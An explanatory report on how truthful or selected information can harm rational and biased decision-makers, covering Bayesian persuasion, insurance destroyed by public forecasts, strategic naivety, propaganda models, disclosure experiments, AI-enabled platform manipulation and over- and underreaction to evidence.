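At a threshold of 1, BigFarm can do no better than run an accurate experiment, and the receiver's utility is 1. Kamenica and Gentzkow note more generally, in a footnote, that if there is one action the sender likes least, a receiver who can commit in advance may promise to take that action whenever she has any doubt left, which forces the sender to disclose everything.

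She has to be able to keep the promise even when keeping it is a mistake. Suppose the lawyer ignores her announcement and brings an experiment with a false-positive rate of 2/7, so that a positive result raises her belief to 0.6. If she keeps her word and finds for the small farm, she has a 40% chance of being right, compared with 60% if she breaks it. A Bayesian-rational person who decides afresh each time will break it, and the lawyer knows this, so the announcement alone won't change what the lawyer does. A legal rule that demanded stronger proof could bind her, but it would also make her rule against the likelier side when the evidence comes from someone with no stake in the case.

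Binding herself helps only because it makes her act differently from how she will want to act when the result comes in. Caring more about wrongful losses of land would not have the same effect. Suppose she thought that wrongly taking a farm was three times as bad as wrongly refusing to hand one over. She would then want a probability of 0.75 before handing over a farm, even without a commitment, and BigFarm would again choose a false-positive rate of 1/7. In 100 cases, ten wrongful takings with a weight of 3 would replace 30 wrongful refusals with a weight of 1, so by her new standard she would again have gained nothing.

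A second source of evidence can help the person being persuaded without any commitment on her part. In the shorter version of *Exploitative informing*, Thorstad imagines a state broadcaster that uses scrupulously honest reporting to win support for a despot's wars, and he argues that competing media would reduce its influence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that after a positive result, even a little more information would help the judge, because she is evenly balanced between convicting and acquitting.

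Suppose she can order a free test that gives the right answer only 60% of the time. If her belief were at 0.5, a negative answer would lower it to 0.4 and BigFarm would lose. BigFarm therefore does best if a positive result from its own test raises her belief to 0.6, where her test can't turn her against it. That requires a false-positive rate of 2/7. BigFarm then wins half of its cases, and she is right 80% of the time. Her test never changes a verdict, but she gains 0.1 because BigFarm has to prepare for it.

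### News that destroys insurance

In all these versions of the courtroom, the judge does at least as well as she would with no information. But a rational person can do worse than that when other people hear the same news.

Suppose two farmers know that a hailstorm will destroy one of their crops, and each is equally likely to be hit. The one who escapes will harvest 100 sacks and the other will have none. Each values $x$ sacks at $\sqrt{x}$, so an extra sack means more to her when she has few, which makes her averse to risk. If each keeps her own harvest, her expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If they agree to split the surviving crop, each is sure of 50 sacks and a utility of about 7.07.

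Before they sign, a forecaster truthfully announces which farm the storm will hit. The farmer who will be spared no longer has any reason to share. Before learning which farm it is, each farmer therefore faces an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing, with an expected utility of 5. A certain 25 sacks would give her the same utility, so she would have given up as many as 25 of her 50 sacks to keep the forecaster quiet.

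The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this kind of loss in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), using a market in which people trade claims to future corn. He concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before trading opened. He also showed that the loss depends on timing. A forecast does the farmers no harm if they hear it after they have signed, and it may help them if they can still act on it. A farmer who knew that hail was coming might harvest early, and if that saved more than about 17 sacks, both farmers would on balance prefer an early announcement.

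Neither farmer could avoid the loss by ignoring the forecast, because neither could make the other ignore it too. If the first farmer alone had received the forecast, in secret, she would have gained from it. She could have agreed to share when her crop was going to fail and declined when it was safe, for an expected utility of about 8.54. Good's theorem holds for information that only she has, but when both farmers hear the forecast, she loses because of how the other farmer uses it.

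Suppose a moneylender published the forecast because he hoped that the ruined farmer would need a loan. He would have acted with intent and made both farmers worse off in expectation, so anybody who defines manipulation by intent and harm would have to include him. But he told the truth openly, and both farmers understood why he did it and responded sensibly. He also threatened no one, so "coercion" doesn't fit. His act is closer to shutting down an insurance office, because publishing the forecast removed an opportunity that both farmers valued.

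### When others know what she knows

A rational person can lose because someone else finds out that she is informed, even if he never learns what she heard. Suppose a woman wants to sell her car to a dealer. The car is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and neither knows which. A sound car is worth 10,000 dollars to her and 12,000 to the dealer, and a faulty one is worth 2,000 to her and 3,000 to him. On average the car is worth 6,000 to her and 7,500 to him, so they agree on a price of 7,000 and she expects to gain 1,000.

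Now a mechanic tells her the car's condition, and the dealer sees them talking. She won't sell a sound car for less than 10,000. At that price she would also sell a faulty one, so the dealer would be paying at least 10,000 for a car worth 7,500 to him on average. He will therefore offer no more than 3,000, and she will sell only if the car is faulty. She then gains at most 1,000, and this happens half the time, so her expected gain is at most 500. That is less than she expected before the mechanic told her. If the dealer hadn't noticed the mechanic, she would have kept a sound car and sold a faulty one for 7,000, and her expected gain would have been 2,500.

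She would like to promise that she will ignore what the mechanic said, but she has the same problem as the judge. Once she knows that the car is sound, selling it for 7,000 would cost her 3,000, and the dealer can work this out too.

This breaks a step in the convexity proof, which treated her best expected payoff as a function of her own beliefs alone. In a game, her payoff also depends on what other people think she has learned. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about auctions, where a bidder with given beliefs may bid differently if she thinks her rivals are well informed. According to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), almost every game can have a negative value of information at the margin, unless the modeller restricts how the game's details may change.

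Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, consider a "maven" who has information relevant to a game he isn't playing. They define his *inducible set* as the outcomes he can make the game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information. (In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's.) They describe this set as a formal expression of his ability to manipulate the game.

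The mechanic can wreck the sale just by letting the dealer see him talk to the owner, because the dealer will then be reasonably wary of buying. A rival buyer might pay him to do this. He would have controlled the outcome without deceiving the dealer or the owner or impairing their judgment. If manipulating a person means getting her to respond badly, he hasn't manipulated either of them, though one could fairly say that he has rigged the game they are in.

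### Threats

A threat is a more direct way to harm a rational person. The car buyer from the start of this report expected to lose 400 dollars if she bought without an inspection, so she would walk away. Suppose she has left a refundable deposit of 500 dollars, and the dealer now says he will keep it unless she buys today. Walking away would cost her 500 dollars and buying would cost her 400 on average, so she correctly chooses to buy. She is now 400 dollars worse off in expectation than if he had honoured the deposit.

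Like Kamenica's survey, Kamenica and Gentzkow class coercion with payments rather than with persuasion. The dealer makes his threat by telling her something, but she is harmed by his policy of keeping the deposit if she walks away, not by hearing about it. If he had already decided to keep the deposit, she would want to know before she walked away. He adopts the policy because he expects her to hear about it and respond sensibly. If he knew that she would never give in, he would have no reason to make the threat, so she too would gain by being able to bind herself in advance.

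A price cut of 500 dollars would also have made her buy, with an expected gain of 100. The dealer changes her payoffs in both cases, and the baseline again determines which is a threat and which is an offer. She was entitled to get her deposit back. If her contract had made the deposit non-refundable from the start, he would only be reminding her of its terms, and the money would be gone whatever she did.

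Carroll and colleagues would call the threat coercion, since she knows what he is doing and hasn't agreed to it. Kenton and colleagues would call it manipulation, because their definition includes pressure backed by a penalty. Either way, a modeller who looked only for harmful signals would miss it.

The threat also has to be believable. The buyer expects to lose 400 dollars by buying, so she will give in only if she thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the dealer will keep her 500-dollar deposit (0.8 × 500 = 400). Even if he knows he would return it if she stood firm, he can get the sale when she overestimates his resolve. Her loss then comes from a mistaken belief about him.

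## People who misjudge the source of their information

Suppose the supplement seller has no laboratory and tells every customer that her test came back positive. The woman from the earlier example thinks he is reporting the result of the real test, so she buys the supplement and expects to gain 2.80 dollars. But he says the same thing to everyone, so the supplement works for only 40% of the people who hear him, and a buyer loses 2 dollars on average. If he had kept quiet, she would have bought nothing and got 0.

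The buyer has applied Bayes' rule correctly and chosen the best action given her beliefs. Her only mistake is about the seller's policy. This is strategic naivety, which means taking a signal at face value because one misjudges how the sender decides what to say.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy she thinks the seller follows and $\pi$ the one he really follows. For each signal $s$ she takes the action $\hat a(s)$ that would be best if $\hat\pi$ were right. On average she receives

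$$\sum_s\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(s\mid\omega)\,u(\hat a(s),\omega).$$

If $\pi$ and $\hat\pi$ are the same, then by Good's theorem her expected payoff is at least what she would get with no signal. If they differ, it can be lower, because she has chosen her actions to suit a different policy.

### Lying to an enemy

Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies set up a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to make the Germans think they would land at Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, asks why anyone would fall for an easily faked message from an enemy. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody does. If the message helped the Germans defend the right place, the Allies would do better to send an uninformative one. The Germans would know this and ignore whatever they saw.

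Crawford points out that equilibrium assumes both that each player makes the best choice given his beliefs and that the players' beliefs about each other are correct. He calls the second assumption "far stronger" than the first. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) relaxes it by allowing some players to be naive about strategy, while others are rational and take that naivety into account. In some of the main cases, the rational players exploit the naive ones without being fooled themselves.

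*Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a simplified version of the game. The Allies have these payoffs, exaggerated for clarity, and the Germans' payoffs are the same numbers with the signs reversed.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

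If everyone is rational, the Allies attack Calais 40% of the time, the Germans defend it 60% of the time, and the Allies get 0.2 on average. Suppose instead that half of all German commanders believe any signal the Allies send, and that the Allies and the other commanders know this. The Allies then do best to feint at Normandy and attack Calais. They get 2 against a believer and −1 against a rational commander, who sees through the feint, for an average of 0.5.

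If only 30% of commanders are believers, the rational ones can compensate for them. After a feint at Normandy, all the believers defend Normandy, and so does one in seven of the rational commanders. Calais then has a defender 60% of the time, as before, and the Allies are back to 0.2 whatever they do. The believers lose nothing by their credulity, because the Allies no longer attack in a way that exploits it. The rational commanders can compensate in this way as long as at most 40% of commanders are believers. So a naive person's losses can depend on how many other people are naive.

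In this version, the Allies feint at Normandy because an undefended Calais is worth more to them than an undefended Normandy. In 1944 they feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy, which Crawford counts among the puzzles that a theory of deception should solve.

People can also misjudge a sender by trusting him too little. Crawford retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the much harder Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and runs into the ambush. The campfires truthfully showed where Kongming was, and the trap worked because he correctly predicted that Cao Cao would expect a lie.

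### Misleading people with true results

A sender can also exploit naivety by choosing which true information to pass on. In 1954 a research committee set up by the tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised studies favouring smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy.

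In the model, a group of scientists compares two actions, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B is a little better, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better or a little worse. In each round, the scientists who currently favour B try it a number of times, share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out thinking that B is probably worse. They run no tests, but they listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and sends the policy makers only the ones that favour A.

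Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and looked at those in which the scientists correctly settled on B. In many settings, the policy makers ended up nearly certain that A was better, even though nobody had faked a result or failed to publish one.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that 20 scientists each try B on ten patients in every round, and that B succeeds 60% of the time but would succeed 40% of the time if it were the worse treatment. A study with $k$ successes multiplies the odds that B is better by $1.5^{2k-10}$. Seven successes multiply them by about 5, and four successes cut them by more than half. The exponent averages +2 across all studies, so together they clearly favour B. By chance, about one study in six has four successes or fewer. The propagandist passes on all of these, which lowers the exponent by about 9.4 per round in total. If a policy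 maker listens to one scientist, his results add only 2 to the exponent on average, so she tends to become surer of the wrong answer each round. She has to listen to at least five of the 20 scientists for the evidence she receives to favour B on average. In the simulations too, policy makers who listen to more scientists are harder to deceive.

The propagandist needs small or noisy studies. If each scientist treated 100 patients instead of ten, fewer than two studies in 100 would favour A.

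Weatherall and colleagues describe the policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence available to them. But they say in a footnote that a policy maker can receive the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist, and will then count it twice. This matters little in the example above, since without the double counting she would need to listen to four scientists instead of five.

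Her more serious mistake is to treat the propagandist's results as if nobody had selected them. Suppose she knew that there were 20 studies and that he passed on every one that favoured A. She would expect about 3 such studies if B were better and about 13 if B were worse, so receiving 3 would make her more confident in B. The same three messages can therefore make her more or less confident in B, depending on what she believes about the person who sent them.

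The propagandist's policy makers also favoured A before they heard any evidence, so their choice is no worse than it would have been with no information. But they are worse off than if they had heard only from the scientists.

### What people infer from silence

In the 1980s economists worked out why it should be hard to mislead a rational buyer by omission, as long as anything the seller does say must be true. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 5. A seller with a 5 will reveal it, since otherwise buyers will group him with worse sellers. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most a 4, so sellers with a 4 will reveal it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a seller with a 1 has no reason to speak, and buyers take silence to mean a 1.

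Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015) with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one member of a pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could reveal the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The other member, the receiver, then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one. Some subjects kept the same role throughout, while others switched roles at random. One group also learned the true number after every round.

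Senders revealed 4s and 5s about 95% of the time and 3s a little over 80% of the time. They revealed 2s only 44.5% of the time and 1s only 11% of the time.

| Treatment | 2s that senders revealed | Average number when senders were silent | Receivers' average guess after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 42% | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 43% | 1.80 | 2.28 |
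| Changing roles, feedback every round | 50% | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would guess about 3. In the groups without feedback, receivers' guesses were roughly 60% of the way from 3 to the right answer. This partial naivety was enough to make hiding a 2 profitable.

Afterwards Jin and colleagues asked the subjects what they thought senders had done. Receivers estimated that senders revealed between 27% and 32% of 2s, when the true figure was between 42% and 50%, so they overestimated how often a silent sender was hiding a 2 or a 3. Their guesses mostly fitted these mistaken beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged the sender's policy more than they misjudged how to act on their beliefs. Senders predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average. People who switched roles also predicted them well as senders, but still made the receivers' mistake as receivers.

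Neither multiplying the payoffs by ten nor showing receivers how often senders had revealed each number over the previous 45 rounds noticeably improved their guesses. Feedback after every round did help. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers in that group guessed 1.50 on average after silence, compared with a true average of 1.46. The published version, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), therefore limits its conclusion to situations without repeated feedback.

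Another 84 people made the same mistake when they played with numbers from 1 to 10 and no feedback. Their average guess after silence was 3.42, but the actual average was 2.62. This was a laboratory experiment with small stakes, and Jin and colleagues say the size of the effect is hard to generalise. But they cite similar findings from real markets. For example, film studios tend to withhold weaker films from critics before release, and audiences don't fully allow for this.

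In the rounds where senders stayed silent, receivers earned about 10% to 13% less than they would have by making the best possible guesses given how senders behaved. But even a fully naive receiver would do no worse in this game than with no messages at all, because she learns the number exactly when the sender reveals it and otherwise guesses 3, as she would have done anyway. The woman who believed the lying seller did worse than she would have with no message, because he led her to buy something she otherwise wouldn't have.

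### A platform that knows what looks good

Sometimes the sender makes no claim about a product, and the only signal is his decision to offer it. The users in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues overlook this signal.

An online platform sells a user one of several products at each moment. Each product is good or bad, and the user can learn which only by using it. Only bad products produce bad news, so bad news proves that a product is bad. Some bad products are "glossy" at first, which means that an attractive feature hides their faults. Glossiness ends at a random time, at a rate $\rho$. A bad product that isn't glossy produces bad news at a rate $\gamma$. The user knows that some products are glossy but can't see which. As long as she gets no bad news, she becomes more confident in the product, though more slowly than if no products were glossy.

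A good product is worth 1 to the buyer and a bad one is worth 0. The platform charges her exactly the probability she assigns to the product being good, so she always expects to break even.

Before AI, the platform knows no more than the user does. It offers the product she rates highest until bad news about it arrives, then offers her next-highest. Her beliefs are right on average, so she does break even.

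With AI, the platform can study similar users to see which products are glossy for a user at the start. In the model, only bad products are ever glossy, so the platform also learns that these products are bad. It doesn't see when the glossiness ends. The user's only bias is that she doesn't realise the platform knows any of this.

Suppose she thinks every product has a 0.5 chance of being good, and half of all bad products start out glossy. Then a quarter of all products are glossy, and two-thirds of the others are good. If the platform offers her a product that isn't glossy, she pays 0.5 for something worth 0.67 on average and gains 0.17. If it offers her a glossy one, she pays 0.5 for something worth nothing. When the platform couldn't tell glossy products from the others, these gains and losses cancelled out.

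Whether the platform offers a glossy product depends on how fast glossiness fades. If it fades quickly, a glossy product will soon produce bad news and stop selling, while a product that isn't glossy has a good chance of selling forever. The platform therefore steers the user away from glossy products. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect, and they prove that when $\rho$ is high enough, AI makes both the user and the platform better off. The user gains partly because she is naive. If she understood that the offer was a recommendation, she would value the product at 0.67, and the platform could charge her that.

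If glossiness fades slowly, a glossy product can sell for a long time before any bad news arrives, and its price rises as the user grows more confident. In the example, if glossiness never ended, the price of a worthless product would climb from 0.5 towards 0.67. The platform then prefers glossy products, even over others that the user rates somewhat higher, which is the manipulation effect. When $\rho$ is low enough, AI raises the platform's profit, but the user loses more than the platform gains.

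A wider choice of products makes this worse, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer. The next table continues the example for the case where glossy products never lose their gloss, so the platform offers a glossy product whenever it has one.

| Number of products | Chance that at least one is glossy | User's average gain when the first offer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 |
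| 2 | 44% | −0.13 |
| 5 | 76% | −0.34 |
| 10 | 94% | −0.46 |

The general theorem requires slow fading, enough products, and initial beliefs all close to one half. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, keeps all three results.

If users were fully rational, there would be an equilibrium in which they treated any offer other than their highest-rated product as a sign of manipulation. The platform then could not use what it knew. This would protect users from glossy products but also prevent the platform from helping them when glossiness fades quickly.

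Acemoglu and colleagues assume this bias and do not measure it. They leave open whether it would last as users got used to AI, and call for empirical work on how common this manipulation is. The experiment on silence gives some reason to think the bias could last, since receivers improved only when they saw the truth after every round, and glossy products delay this kind of feedback.

### Accurate data and a mistaken prior

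A person can end up worse off even when the sender shows her true data and doesn't select the results. Suppose she has to choose between two slot machines, a problem known as a two-armed bandit. She thinks machine A pays about 1 dollar per play on average and machine B about 2 dollars, with a standard deviation of 1 dollar around each estimate. In fact A pays 50 cents and B pays 67. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she would choose B.

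Now someone shows her a complete and accurate record of B's payouts. If single payouts have a standard deviation of 1 dollar around the machine's average, four plays averaging 67 cents are enough to lower her estimate of B to (2 + 4 × 0.67)/5, about 93 cents. She still thinks that A pays 1 dollar, so she switches to A and loses 17 cents per play. After 100 plays, her estimate of B would be 68 cents, almost exactly right. Her beliefs are now much more accurate, but her choice is worse. So it isn't enough to ask whether she understands the world better after the sender has influenced her.

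She could not have foreseen this. Given her prior, she should have expected B's record to help her, and across many pairs of machines whose payouts matched that prior, such records would help her on average. The record hurts her here because both machines are worse than she thinks and it corrects only her error about B. A sender who knew the true averages and earned a commission on machine A could do this to her deliberately. If she suspected this, she might wonder why he had shown her nothing about A.

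If she keeps playing, she will soon correct the mistake. Two plays on A that average 50 cents would lower her estimate of it to 67 cents, just below her estimate of B after 100 plays, so she would go back to B after losing about 33 cents. But some choices, such as a pension or an operation, are hard to repeat.

### Whether a mistaken belief about the sender is irrational

A person can be Bayesian-rational even if her probabilities are wrong. One could therefore object that the woman who buys from the lying seller is rational, and that information can harm rational people after all.

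The objection is correct about the definition, and it shows that the claim about free information has two versions. The subjective version is that a Bayesian-rational person never expects, by her own probabilities, to do worse with a free signal than without it. This is true of the woman listening to the seller, who before he speaks expects to gain 1.40 dollars, and of the gambler looking at B's record. The objective version is that she will in fact do no worse on average. This also requires her probabilities for the state and for the sender's policy to match how often things happen. Economists usually ensure this by assuming equilibrium, the stronger assumption that Crawford separates from rationality.

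Even accurate probabilities don't protect her from every sender. Suppose that 60% of sellers pass on the real test result, that the other 40% always say it was positive, and that she knows these figures but can't tell the sellers apart. After a positive report, her probability that the supplement works is just over 0.5, so she buys. She gains 1.40 dollars on average with the honest sellers and loses 2 with the liars, so her overall average is 0.6 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.04 dollars. She therefore does slightly better by listening than by ignoring everyone. But a particular liar still costs her 2 dollars on average, and he does it secretly and on purpose. Most people would say that he has manipulated her, although she has made no mistake. The objective version of the claim is true here only as an average over all the sellers she might have met.

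If the share of honest sellers fell below 10/17, about 59%, she would stop buying. Liars could therefore multiply until they cancelled out the whole benefit she got from the honest sellers' tests.

Another reply to the objection is that a sensible person would learn. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a seller uses the real test and a 10% chance that he always says "positive". She visits him every week about a different supplement, each with a 0.4 chance of working for her. An honest seller reports a positive result half the time, so each positive report halves the odds that he is honest. After three positive reports, she gives him only a 53% chance of being honest, and on the fourth visit she refuses to buy. She has lost about 6 dollars by then, and she didn't need to find out whether the first three supplements worked.

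If she had assigned zero probability to his lying, she would never have caught him. She would have taken ten positive reports in a row for a 1-in-1,024 coincidence and bought again. The users in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues are in the same position because they never consider that the platform might know which products are glossy. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so these users need a new hypothesis, which the rule doesn't supply.

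A modeller can't rely on the subjective version to detect manipulation, because by that measure the lying seller does the woman no harm. The objective version counts her loss, but somebody has to supply the true probabilities. Acemoglu and colleagues judge the user's welfare by what they call "true events", which they know because they wrote the model. By the user's own estimate, she breaks even with or without AI.

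Testing the averaging property with the sender's probabilities doesn't separate manipulation from honest teaching, even though the sender usually knows more than she does. The lying seller can predict that her belief will rise from 0.4 to 0.64, so the property fails under his probabilities. It also fails for an honest technician who already knows that the supplement works for her, and who therefore expects the real test to raise her belief to 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.544 on average.

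The sender's estimate of her payoff is more useful. The technician expects the test to gain her 8 dollars if he knows that the supplement works, and to cost her 3 if he knows that it doesn't, because there is a 30% chance that a false positive will make her buy. A seller who knew that the supplement didn't work and suggested the test in the hope of a false positive would be using an honest test and a true report to take her money. To protect herself, she would have to realise that his suggestion was itself a signal.

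## People who draw the wrong conclusions from evidence

Suppose the woman who is considering the supplement goes to another laboratory with a much weaker test. The result is positive with probability 0.5 if the supplement works for her and 0.4 if it doesn't. The laboratory is honest, and she knows both figures. The overall probability of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44, so a positive result should raise her probability that the supplement works from 0.4 to 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. Buying is worthwhile only if that probability is above 0.5, so a Bayesian-rational person wouldn't buy after either result.

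This woman overestimates how strongly a positive result shows that the supplement works. The result raises her probability that it works to 0.6, so she buys it. The supplement works for only 45% of the people who get that result, so she loses about 91 cents on average when she buys, or 40 cents averaged over both results. Without the test she would have lost nothing. She was right to trust the laboratory and knew how accurate its test was, so her only mistake was the conclusion she drew from the result.

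### Overreaction

A person overreacts to a test result if it moves her belief further from her prior than Bayes' rule would, and underreacts if it moves her belief in the right direction but not as far. In *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024), von Beringe and Whitmeyer ask how much an enemy (the "principal") could make each kind of person lose. The enemy knows how accurate the test is and how she misreads it, but doesn't see her result. Once she has seen it, he offers her a choice of bets, and she can refuse them all for a payoff of 0. They say he can *exploit* her if he can make her average loss as large as he likes.

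The principal needs only one bet to exploit someone who overreacts to evidence. After the weak test, the correct probability that the supplement works is 0.36 if the result is negative and 0.45 if it is positive, but the woman raises her estimate to 0.6 after a positive result. The principal can therefore offer her a bet that breaks even at any probability between 0.45 and 0.6. If he chooses 0.5, she wins 1,000 dollars if the supplement works and loses 1,000 if it doesn't. Someone who reasoned correctly would refuse after either result, but she accepts after a positive one because the bet looks favourable at 0.6. Averaged over both test results, she loses 40 dollars. If he raises the stakes to 100,000 dollars, she still accepts, and her average loss rises to 4,000 dollars.

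The construction also works when there are more than two states. Let $x$ be a list of probabilities, one for each state, and $\hat x$ the woman's mistaken posterior. If $\hat x$ isn't a weighted average of the correct posteriors, some flat surface $\alpha\cdot x=\beta$ separates it from all of them. The principal offers her a bet with expected payoff $\lambda(\alpha\cdot x-\beta)$, which is positive at $\hat x$ and negative at every correct posterior. He can make $\lambda$ as large as he wants. Real customers run out of savings, and most become more careful as the stakes rise, so their losses would be limited.

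The principal can also exploit *confirmatory bias*, which leads people to sometimes mistake evidence against their view for evidence in its favour. Suppose the woman starts at 0.6 and takes the original, better test. A positive result should take her to 0.8 and a negative one to 0.3, but half the time she reads a negative result as positive. For just under 16 dollars, the principal offers her a ticket that pays 20 if the supplement works. She buys it whenever she thinks her result was positive, because at 0.8 the ticket is worth slightly more than its price. In one test out of five she misreads a negative result and buys a ticket worth only 6 dollars, so she loses about 2 dollars per test on average.

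### Underreaction

The principal can't exploit someone who underreacts to evidence. The simplest case is a single bet, whose expected payoff rises or falls in a straight line as her probability changes. If the bet looks bad at her prior, she accepts only when the evidence makes it look good. The correct posterior lies further in the same direction, so the bet would look even better there, and she is right to accept. If the bet looks good at her prior, she refuses only when the evidence turns her against it. That evidence would turn a Bayesian against it too, so she is right to refuse. She therefore does at least as well as someone who always accepts, who would gain on average. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer extend the proof to any number of bets by adding them one at a time.

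Underreaction still hurts her, because she misses opportunities. If the original test raised her belief only from 0.4 to 0.49 instead of 0.64, she would never buy, and would lose the 1.40 dollars the test was worth. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that someone who underreacts can also do worse with more information than with less. In the paper's example, a person starts with a belief of 0.5 and can take an action that gains 20 or loses 30, so she should act only if her belief is above 0.6. She always changes her belief half as much as she should.

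Suppose an underreactor starts with a belief of 0.5 that she should act, and moves only half as far as the evidence warrants. A simple test gives a bad result a third of the time, which proves that she shouldn't act, and otherwise a good result, which should raise her belief to 0.75. She raises it only to 0.625, but that is enough for her to act, and her average gain is 5. A more detailed test divides the good results equally into fairly good ones, which should take her to 0.625, and very good ones, which should take her to 0.875. A Bayesian would act on both and still gain 5. The underreactor reaches only 0.5625 after a fairly good result, so she acts only on the very good ones and gains 4.58. Somebody who wanted her not to act could therefore make her less likely to do so without lying, by insisting that she look at the detailed results.

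Whitmeyer proves this problem is general. Among all rules that make a person's belief depend only on the correct posterior, Bayes' rule is the only one for which extra information never hurts and sometimes helps.

Whitmeyer also points out that these losses depend on whose probabilities the modeller uses. If the modeller uses the ones a person holds when she acts, even an overreactor can't lose by receiving information. The woman at 0.6, for example, thinks she has gained 2 dollars by buying the supplement. Her loss appears only when the modeller uses the correct posterior, which Whitmeyer calls evaluating her "paternalistically".

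Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that underreaction may be common because it is safer. People mostly underreact in laboratory experiments where they know the prior and the accuracy of the signal. But surveys of professional forecasters, households and investors find overreaction to news, and one proposed explanation is that these situations are more complex. If so, a seller might do better to give a customer complicated evidence than clear evidence. This is speculative, because a seller who makes the evidence harder to read can't be sure which way it will push the customer.

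### Designing evidence for someone who misreads it

The principal had to use the evidence that already existed, while BigFarm's lawyer could choose the experiment and gained a great deal even though the judge was rational. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang 2020) analyzes what happens when the receiver is not rational.

Their method applies whenever the receiver believes a fixed distortion $D(x)$ of the correct posterior $x$, however the signal was generated. The sender can then plan as he would for a Bayesian, by choosing correct posteriors that average to the prior, except that he works out her action at $D(x)$ instead of at $x$.

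Many of the non-Bayesian rules that economists use have this form. With two states and an even prior, a rule from the economist David Grether turns a correct posterior of $x$ into $x^\beta/(x^\beta+(1-x)^\beta)$. When $\beta$ is 2, a person whose posterior should be 0.6 overreacts and ends up at 0.69. When $\beta$ is below 1, she underreacts. The method also covers a Bayesian who starts from a different prior.

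Here is BigFarm's best experiment against four kinds of judge. All of them start with a belief of 0.3 and find for BigFarm only if it reaches 0.5. As before, the judge's expected utility is her chance of being right.

| Judge | Correct posterior that BigFarm must produce | Cases it wins, out of 100 | Cases it wins wrongly | Judge's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 0.70 |
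| Moves half as far as she should | 0.7 | 43 | 13 | 0.87 |
| Moves twice as far as she should | 0.4 | 75 | 45 | 0.55 |
| Never changes her mind | none would work | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The overreacting judge does worse than she would with no evidence, which can't happen to a Bayesian judge. The underreacting judge does better than the Bayesian one, because BigFarm has to bring her stronger evidence. Her bias has the same effect as a binding promise to rule for BigFarm only if it is at least 70% likely to be in the right. The same bias would hurt her if the evidence came from an impartial expert. If he showed that BigFarm was 60% likely to be in the right, she would think it only 45% likely and rule against it.

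De Clippel and Zhang similarly find that, in a model where a firm designs information to sell a product, a customer who reads the evidence with a bias against the product may do better on average than an unbiased one. They also prove that, among updating rules with an invertible distortion, no rule is better than another for the sender in every situation. Bayes' rule is one of these rules, so a receiver who makes mistakes isn't always easier to manipulate.

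A sender gains nothing by releasing information to a Bayesian receiver in stages instead of all at once. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) extends de Clippel and Zhang's model to two stages because this may no longer be true when the receiver misreads evidence. For example, a woman might be 60% sure that the supplement works and ignore any news that would change her belief by less than 10 percentage points. Three pieces of bad news arrive, each 0.7 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't. If they arrive a week apart, she ignores each one, because it would only lower her belief to 51%, and she buys the supplement. If they arrived together, they would lower her belief to 34%, so a manufacturer who has to publish bad news would prefer to spread it out.

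### Sources that repeat each other

The weak test can also mislead someone who updates correctly on each result but counts the same result more than once. After one positive result, the woman raises her probability that the supplement works to 0.45, as she should, and doesn't buy it. Then she reads about the same result in a magazine and treats the article as a second test. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the supplement works by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, so counting this one twice takes her to 0.51, and she buys. If ten outlets carried the result and she counted each report as a separate test, she would reach 0.86.

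In correlation neglect, a person knows how reliable each source is but wrongly assumes that the sources are independent. This resembles strategic naivety because she misunderstands how the sender's signals are related, but she judges each signal correctly on its own.

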